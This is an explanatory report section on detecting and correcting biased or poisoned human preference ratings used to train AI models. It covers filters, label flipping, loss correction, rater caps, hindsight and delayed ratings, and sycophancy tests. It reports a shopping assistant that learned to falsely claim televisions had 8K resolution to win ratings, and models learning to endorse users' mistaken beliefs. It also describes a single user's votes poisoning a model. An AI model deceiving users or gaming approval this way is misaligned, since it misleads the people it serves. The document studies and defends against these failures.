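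One reason to begin with groups is the computing time needed to estimate susceptibilities, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, although the resulting weights also worked well on smaller and larger models from the same family. With only eight cohorts, a company could skip the estimates and retrain the reward model eight times, leaving out one cohort each time. It would also need to retrain without random groups of the same size and mix of topics, since losing any large block of ratings changes a model. If removing the long-term users' ratings reduced the reward for unjustified praise much more than removing a matched random group did, the company would know that those ratings had contributed to the bias. It would still need the randomised comparison of exposed and unexposed users to learn whether using the assistant had caused the long-term users' taste for such praise.

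## Does removing or correcting suspect ratings work?

Once an auditor has identified suspect ratings, the company can delete them, give them less weight, or flip them so that the rejected reply counts as the winner. It can also limit how much any one user contributes, correct the training loss for the errors it expects, or collect better evidence. Cleaning can improve a model when the bad ratings are scattered mistakes, but it helps much less when most users share the same bias, and can even strengthen that bias.

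### What a filter removes

Suppose 4% of a company's 100,000 ratings are contaminated. Its detector catches 80% of the contaminated ratings and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones, so it flags 3,200 of the 4,000 contaminated ratings and 9,600 of the 96,000 clean ones. Only a quarter of the 12,800 flagged ratings are contaminated, because clean ratings far outnumber contaminated ones.

| What the company does with flagged ratings | Share of bad ratings afterwards | Effect on the 9,600 good ones |
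|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0% | None |
| Deletes them | 0.9% | Lost |
| Halves their weight | 2.6% | Half their weight lost |
| Flips them | 10.4% | They become wrong |
| Has trusted judges check each one | 0.8% | None, if the judges make no mistakes |

Flipping flagged ratings reduces the number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong. Deletion can work with a less accurate detector, because it lowers the share of wrong ratings whenever the detector flags them at a higher rate than correct ones.

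The detector in this example is invented, but its precision is realistic. When Song and colleagues audited top-rated answers in HelpSteer2, their method flagged 70 pairs. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of them (26%), compared with 4 of 70 unflagged pairs. On hh-rlhf, the researchers also tried deleting pairs by score alone, which removed 8,344 pairs, including 4,969 that Gemini had cleared. The resulting model was 0.34 points more accurate than one trained without cleaning, while the more careful repair improved accuracy by 0.51 points. The false alarms therefore did little damage to average accuracy, but the differences are too small to rank the treatments.

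A filter can remove a much larger share of one group's good ratings than its overall false alarm rate suggests. Suppose a tenth of the good ratings come from people who like blunt answers, and the detector wrongly flags 40% of theirs because they disagree with most other users. If it flags 6.7% of everyone else's good ratings, the overall false alarm rate is still 10%, but the blunt group's share of the remaining good ratings falls from 10% to 6.7%. Song and colleagues' exemption for rare prompts would not protect this group's unusual opinions about answers to common prompts. An auditor with provenance records could at least compare removal rates between groups.

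A detector's error rates can also change with the subject. The classifier of users' reactions in *Learning through Discernment* used a confidence threshold meant to keep it from mistaking more than 3% of rejections for approval. When the researcher left one type of task out of its training, the error rate on that type ranged from 0.5% to 8.1%, with the highest rate for booking and ordering.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

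*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) tested 13 methods on four public datasets of paired comparisons. Some methods use a judge to check each label, either GPT-4o, a committee of six public reward models, or a set of reward models trained on the dataset itself. Methods that use the last kind of judge pick out the pairs where the chosen reply has the smallest lead in score over the rejected one. Other methods use a difficulty score, which measures how much the prompt helps a language model predict the reply. Two methods ignore the labels and keep about 6,000 prompts, selected for their complexity or variety.

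The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned dataset with direct preference optimisation and scored its replies with a separate reward model. The table ranks the methods by their simple average across the datasets.

| Method | hh-rlhf | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee majority, delete | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 | 6.71 |
| Keep varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 | 6.13 |
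| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 | 6.07 |
| Difficulty gap between replies, delete | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 | 5.92 |
| Small reward gap, delete | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 | 5.81 |
| **No cleaning** | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 | 5.73 |
| GPT-4o judge, delete | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 | 5.72 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 | 5.20 |
| Small reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 | 5.17 |
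| Difficulty gap between replies, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 | 5.03 |
| Difficulty of chosen reply, delete | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 | 4.97 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 | 4.92 |
| Committee unanimous, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 | 4.86 |
| Committee unanimous, delete | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 | 4.70 |

Eight of the 13 cleaning methods, including all five that flipped labels, scored worse on average than no cleaning. Only deletion by majority vote improved the score on every dataset. It also raised the score in 26 of 28 tests with other training algorithms and in 11 of 16 with other base models.

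To see why flipping failed, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product information. Both replies to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, so reversing the label doesn't help. The GPT-4o judge had a similar problem when both replies were harmful, because it had to pick one and so would keep the pair about half the time. The committee's votes were more likely to split on these pairs.

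The ranking is less certain than it may appear in the table. A unanimous vote removes fewer pairs than a majority vote, so its results should fall between those of majority deletion and no cleaning. Instead it came last, which may mean that results vary a lot between training runs. The reward model that scored the replies was not on the committee, but its preferences may be similar to the committee's. Because nobody knows which labels were wrong, the benchmark can't measure how many errors each method missed or how many good labels it removed.

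### A filter built on human judgements

Flipping worked much better in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), whose filter relied on far more human work. The researchers started with 40 million public comparisons. Annotators checked a small part of them, using search engines to verify facts and running code to test it. Language models labelled more pairs after reading similar examples that people had verified. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs and two reward models for filtering. The "gold" model was trained only on labels that people had verified, and the "best" model on the language models' labels.

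For the remaining pairs, the main test was whether the recorded label agreed with the gold model and with either the best model or the language-model judges. The researchers checked samples of the results against human judgement.

| Reward models used to filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier public models combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best model | 78% | 79% |
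| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

These figures help explain the conflict with Yeh and Li's results. Two in five flips were wrong with the earlier public models, compared with only about one in twelve with the new pair of filters.

In a smaller experiment with an early version of the data, reward models trained on uncleaned pairs averaged 72.2 on a set of benchmarks after eight rounds. Filtering raised the average to 79.0, and adding flipped pairs raised it to 83.0. Without human guidance, the same two steps gave averages of 74.2 and 74.5.

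The quality of the human checking also mattered. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two replies improved the first reward model by 0.4 points, while those with guidelines and outside tools improved it by 3.2. Liu and colleagues assume that each human label costs 50 cents. At that price, checking all 12,800 flagged ratings in the earlier example would cost $6,400, which is little for a large company.

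But unlike a chat product's feedback, the pairs in the second stage were not originally labelled by people, so the 92% probably reflects how well the filter corrects machines' choices. Users' ratings may be harder to correct because a user may have had a good reason that an annotator cannot see.

### Correcting the loss

Deleting and flipping treat each rating as either right or wrong. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the ratings, estimates how likely each one is to be wrong, and adjusts the loss to compensate. The method works on ratings of single replies, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and similar reactions.

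Let $\mu$ be the chance that a good reply gets a negative rating and $\nu$ the chance that a bad reply gets a positive one. Both can vary from reply to reply. Write $\ell_1$ for the loss if the reply is labelled good and $\ell_0$ for the loss if it is labelled bad. The corrected losses are

$$\tilde\ell_{\text{up}} = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_1 - \mu\,\ell_0}{1-\mu-\nu}, \qquad \tilde\ell_{\text{down}} = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\ell_0 - \nu\,\ell_1}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

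Suppose users reject 10% of good replies and approve of 30% of bad ones. A thumbs-up then counts as $1.17\,\ell_1 - 0.17\,\ell_0$ and a thumbs-down as $1.5\,\ell_0 - 0.5\,\ell_1$. A bad reply gets a thumbs-up 30% of the time and a thumbs-down 70% of the time, so its average loss is

$$0.3\,(1.17\,\ell_1 - 0.17\,\ell_0) + 0.7\,(1.5\,\ell_0 - 0.5\,\ell_1) = \ell_0,$$

which is what a correct label would have given. Any single rating may still mislead the model, but the errors cancel on average.

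The correction is only as good as the estimated error rates. Pan and colleagues estimate these by looking for rates that make the corrected ratings resemble a small set of clean judgements, comparing mainly similar conversations. They measure the resemblance with optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one set of data into another with the least total change.

The researchers kept 5% of each training set clean and added artificial errors to the rest. They then used $R^2$ to measure how well each reward model predicted the true labels. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

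| | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Best of 20 other methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating a separate error rate for each reply was essential. With a single rate for the whole dataset, CleanRM's result on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. Some rival methods had a lower average absolute error than CleanRM on all three datasets. Its reward model also produced safer chat models. Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 on HarmBench, a test of resistance to harmful requests, when trained with CleanRM's reward model, compared with 0.665 when trained with the uncorrected one.

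The artificial errors depended only on the prompt and reply, and so do the method's estimates, but shaping also depends on who is rating. A company could use the provenance record to add the user's earlier exposure as an input, though Pan and colleagues did not test this. A clean set of the same relative size would also be a significant expense. For a million ratings, 5% is 50,000 judgements, which would cost $25,000 at the price Liu and colleagues assume.

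### Limiting any one user's influence

Deliberate misuse needs a separate defence because a few people can cause it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) reports that one ordinary user's votes could change a model's behaviour for everyone in tests on seven-billion-parameter models with simulated feedback logs. A company therefore can't assume that many honest ratings will outweigh a few dishonest ones.

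The simplest rater-level defence is to cap the number of ratings counted from each user. If 990 users give two ratings each and ten users give 200 each, the ten supply just over half of all ratings. If the company counts at most ten ratings per user, their share falls to about 5%. A cap would also reduce the selection effect that arises when frequent users rate more often than newcomers.

But frequent raters aren't necessarily dishonest. A programmer who rates code every day may be the best judge of it, and a cap on ratings per account would discard most of that person's judgements. Because the cap applies to each account separately, it also offers little protection against a coordinated group unless the company checks for coordination too.

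Most published defences assess individual comparisons and do not consider who made them. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give less weight to comparisons about which their reward estimate is uncertain. They prove a limit on the system's total shortfall compared with the best possible policy. Leaving out smaller terms, the limit has the form

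$$a\sqrt{K} + b\,C,$$

where $K$ is the number of rounds of feedback, $C$ is the total amount of corruption, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the problem. Dividing by $K$ gives the average shortfall per round. If a few saboteurs can corrupt only a fixed amount of feedback, the average falls towards zero as honest feedback accumulates. If a constant share of the feedback is corrupt, $C$ grows along with $K$ and the second term never goes away.

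*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) likewise assumes that an attacker can flip only a limited number of labels. It also notes that researchers have paid little attention to deliberate attacks on stored preference data. Guarantees based on this limit help against a small hostile group but offer little protection when an assistant has gradually changed the tastes of millions of users.

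### When most users have been shaped

Agreement filters treat the majority's ratings as sound and departures from them as contamination. If most users have come to like unjustified praise, both these filters and the search for contradictory ratings remove the ratings of people who still object to it.

This can leave the company worse off than no filtering. In the earlier example about muscle turning into fat, raters picked the agreeing answer 62% of the time, and training raised the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 53%. Suppose the company first runs a filter that mistakes half of the dissenting choices for noise. The remaining choices favour agreement by 62 to 19, or 77%. The odds of agreement in the trained model are then

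$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \left(\frac{62}{19}\right)^2 \approx 4.6,$$

which means that it endorses the myth 82% of the time. Raters would look more consistent after the filtering, and a reward model would predict their remaining choices more accurately, so the usual checks would suggest that the data had improved.

A committee of outside reward models is safer only if its members make different mistakes. If six models each independently misjudge 30% of pairs, a majority will be wrong on only 7%. If they all have the same bias, the majority will be wrong on 30%. Shared bias is plausible, since Shapira and colleagues found that all three of their public reward models favoured agreement with a mistaken user on a similar proportion of prompts.

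CleanRM can cope with some shared bias because it compares ratings with clean judgements instead of with the majority. Suppose users approve of 60% of bad replies and 90% of good ones. Most ratings of bad replies are wrong, but the correction still works in principle because good replies get approval more often. A thumbs-down would then count as $3\,\ell_0 - 2\,\ell_1$. These large multipliers amplify chance variation, so the company needs more data.

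Pan and colleagues' proof requires $\mu + \nu$ to be below 1, which means users must be more likely to approve good replies than bad ones. If users approved 70% of bad replies and only 65% of good ones, the sum would be 0.70 + 0.35 = 1.05 and the guarantee would not hold. As with influence scores, the clean judgements must also come from people who do not share the bias.

Removing the worst examples only partly worked in Williams and colleagues' simulations. To correct a bias that most users share, a company needs evidence other than those users' immediate reactions.

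### Ratings given after the consequences

A shopping assistant can earn a good rating by making a product sound better than it is, because the customer discovers the truth only after rating the conversation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove this incentive by showing the rater the outcome before asking for a rating. A language model played the customer, talked to the assistant and decided what to buy. It rated the service only after being told whether the product met its requirements. The researchers call this hindsight simulation.

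For comparison, the researchers trained another assistant on ratings given immediately after the conversation. As training went on, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell. This assistant learned, for example, to claim falsely that televisions had 8K resolution.

The researchers then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, each in a shopping scenario with specific requirements. Participants rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met those requirements. The value score was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

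| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that measured only immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between these assistants. Delayed ratings revealed a large one.

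Simulated outcomes can help even when they are imperfect. A simulation may wrongly predict how a purchase turns out, but the assistant can't make the predicted outcome more favorable by exaggerating, because the simulation doesn't use the assistant's claims. The assistant therefore has less reason to mislead the user, though it can still learn the wrong lesson from a bad prediction.

Shopping is a favourable case because a product either has a feature or lacks it, and the simulation can reveal which at once. It is harder to predict whether advice to leave a partner will turn out well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes would need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight also corrects a user's mistaken beliefs but may not change what they have come to like. Someone who has learned to enjoy praise may still enjoy it after hearing that their business plan failed.

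The alternative is to wait for real consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that asks users to rate a conversation soon after it ends and again after a related event. For example, if someone asks ChatGPT about holiday destinations and later receives a booking confirmation, the extension asks whether the advice influenced the decision and whether the user would now rate it differently.

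Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations and collected second ratings for 71 of them. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most changes in trust were downward. Participants said they changed their minds after checking other sources or looking again at their options. The pilot is promising, but its statistical evidence is weak. The change in trust only just passed the usual threshold ($p = 0.045$), and the researchers measured several qualities, so one such result was more likely to occur by chance.

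Delayed ratings are also more intrusive to collect than a click. BITE has to detect related activity in the user's browser and email, and it cannot determine whether the advice caused that activity. To limit the intrusion, it stores browsing data on the user's computer and asks for permission before uploading the relevant part. People who agree to share such data may differ from those who refuse. Also, 61% of the conversations never received a second rating, so a company that trained only on delayed ratings would learn mostly about tasks with visible results, such as bookings and purchases.

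### Judges without exposure and tests without ratings

Using an assistant can change how people rate it, and ratings from people who have not used it avoid this effect. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants rated a chatbot as slightly more competent with each session, whether or not it personalised its replies, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. Familiarity may have raised their opinion of the chatbot, or they may have become better at using it. Only the first explanation would be a reason to prefer newcomers' ratings.

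Unexposed judges are also hard to find when more than a billion people use AI. A company could collect more ratings from new users in their first week, but many of them will have used a competitor's assistant. It could also pay people who rarely use any assistant, though they may differ from its customers in age, work or attitudes to technology. Unexposed judges still have ordinary rater biases, and they may not know what the user needed when they read someone else's conversation. They are therefore most useful as a comparison group, and the company can use expert judgment or later outcomes to determine which group was right.

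Separate tests for sycophancy can reveal a problem without relying on user approval or identifying the ratings that caused it. A tester can check whether a model's assessment of a piece of work follows the user's stated opinion, as Papadatos and Freedman did with poems, without knowing how good the work is. Shapira and colleagues derived an agreement penalty that builds a test for false agreement into the reward itself.

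Liang and colleagues ran a general sycophancy test on their shopping assistants. The original model scored 68.5%, compared with 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight ratings (lower is better). These differences are small compared with the gap in regret, so a company that relied on the general test alone might have concluded that the assistants were much the same. Tests therefore need to resemble the conversations in which users seek advice.
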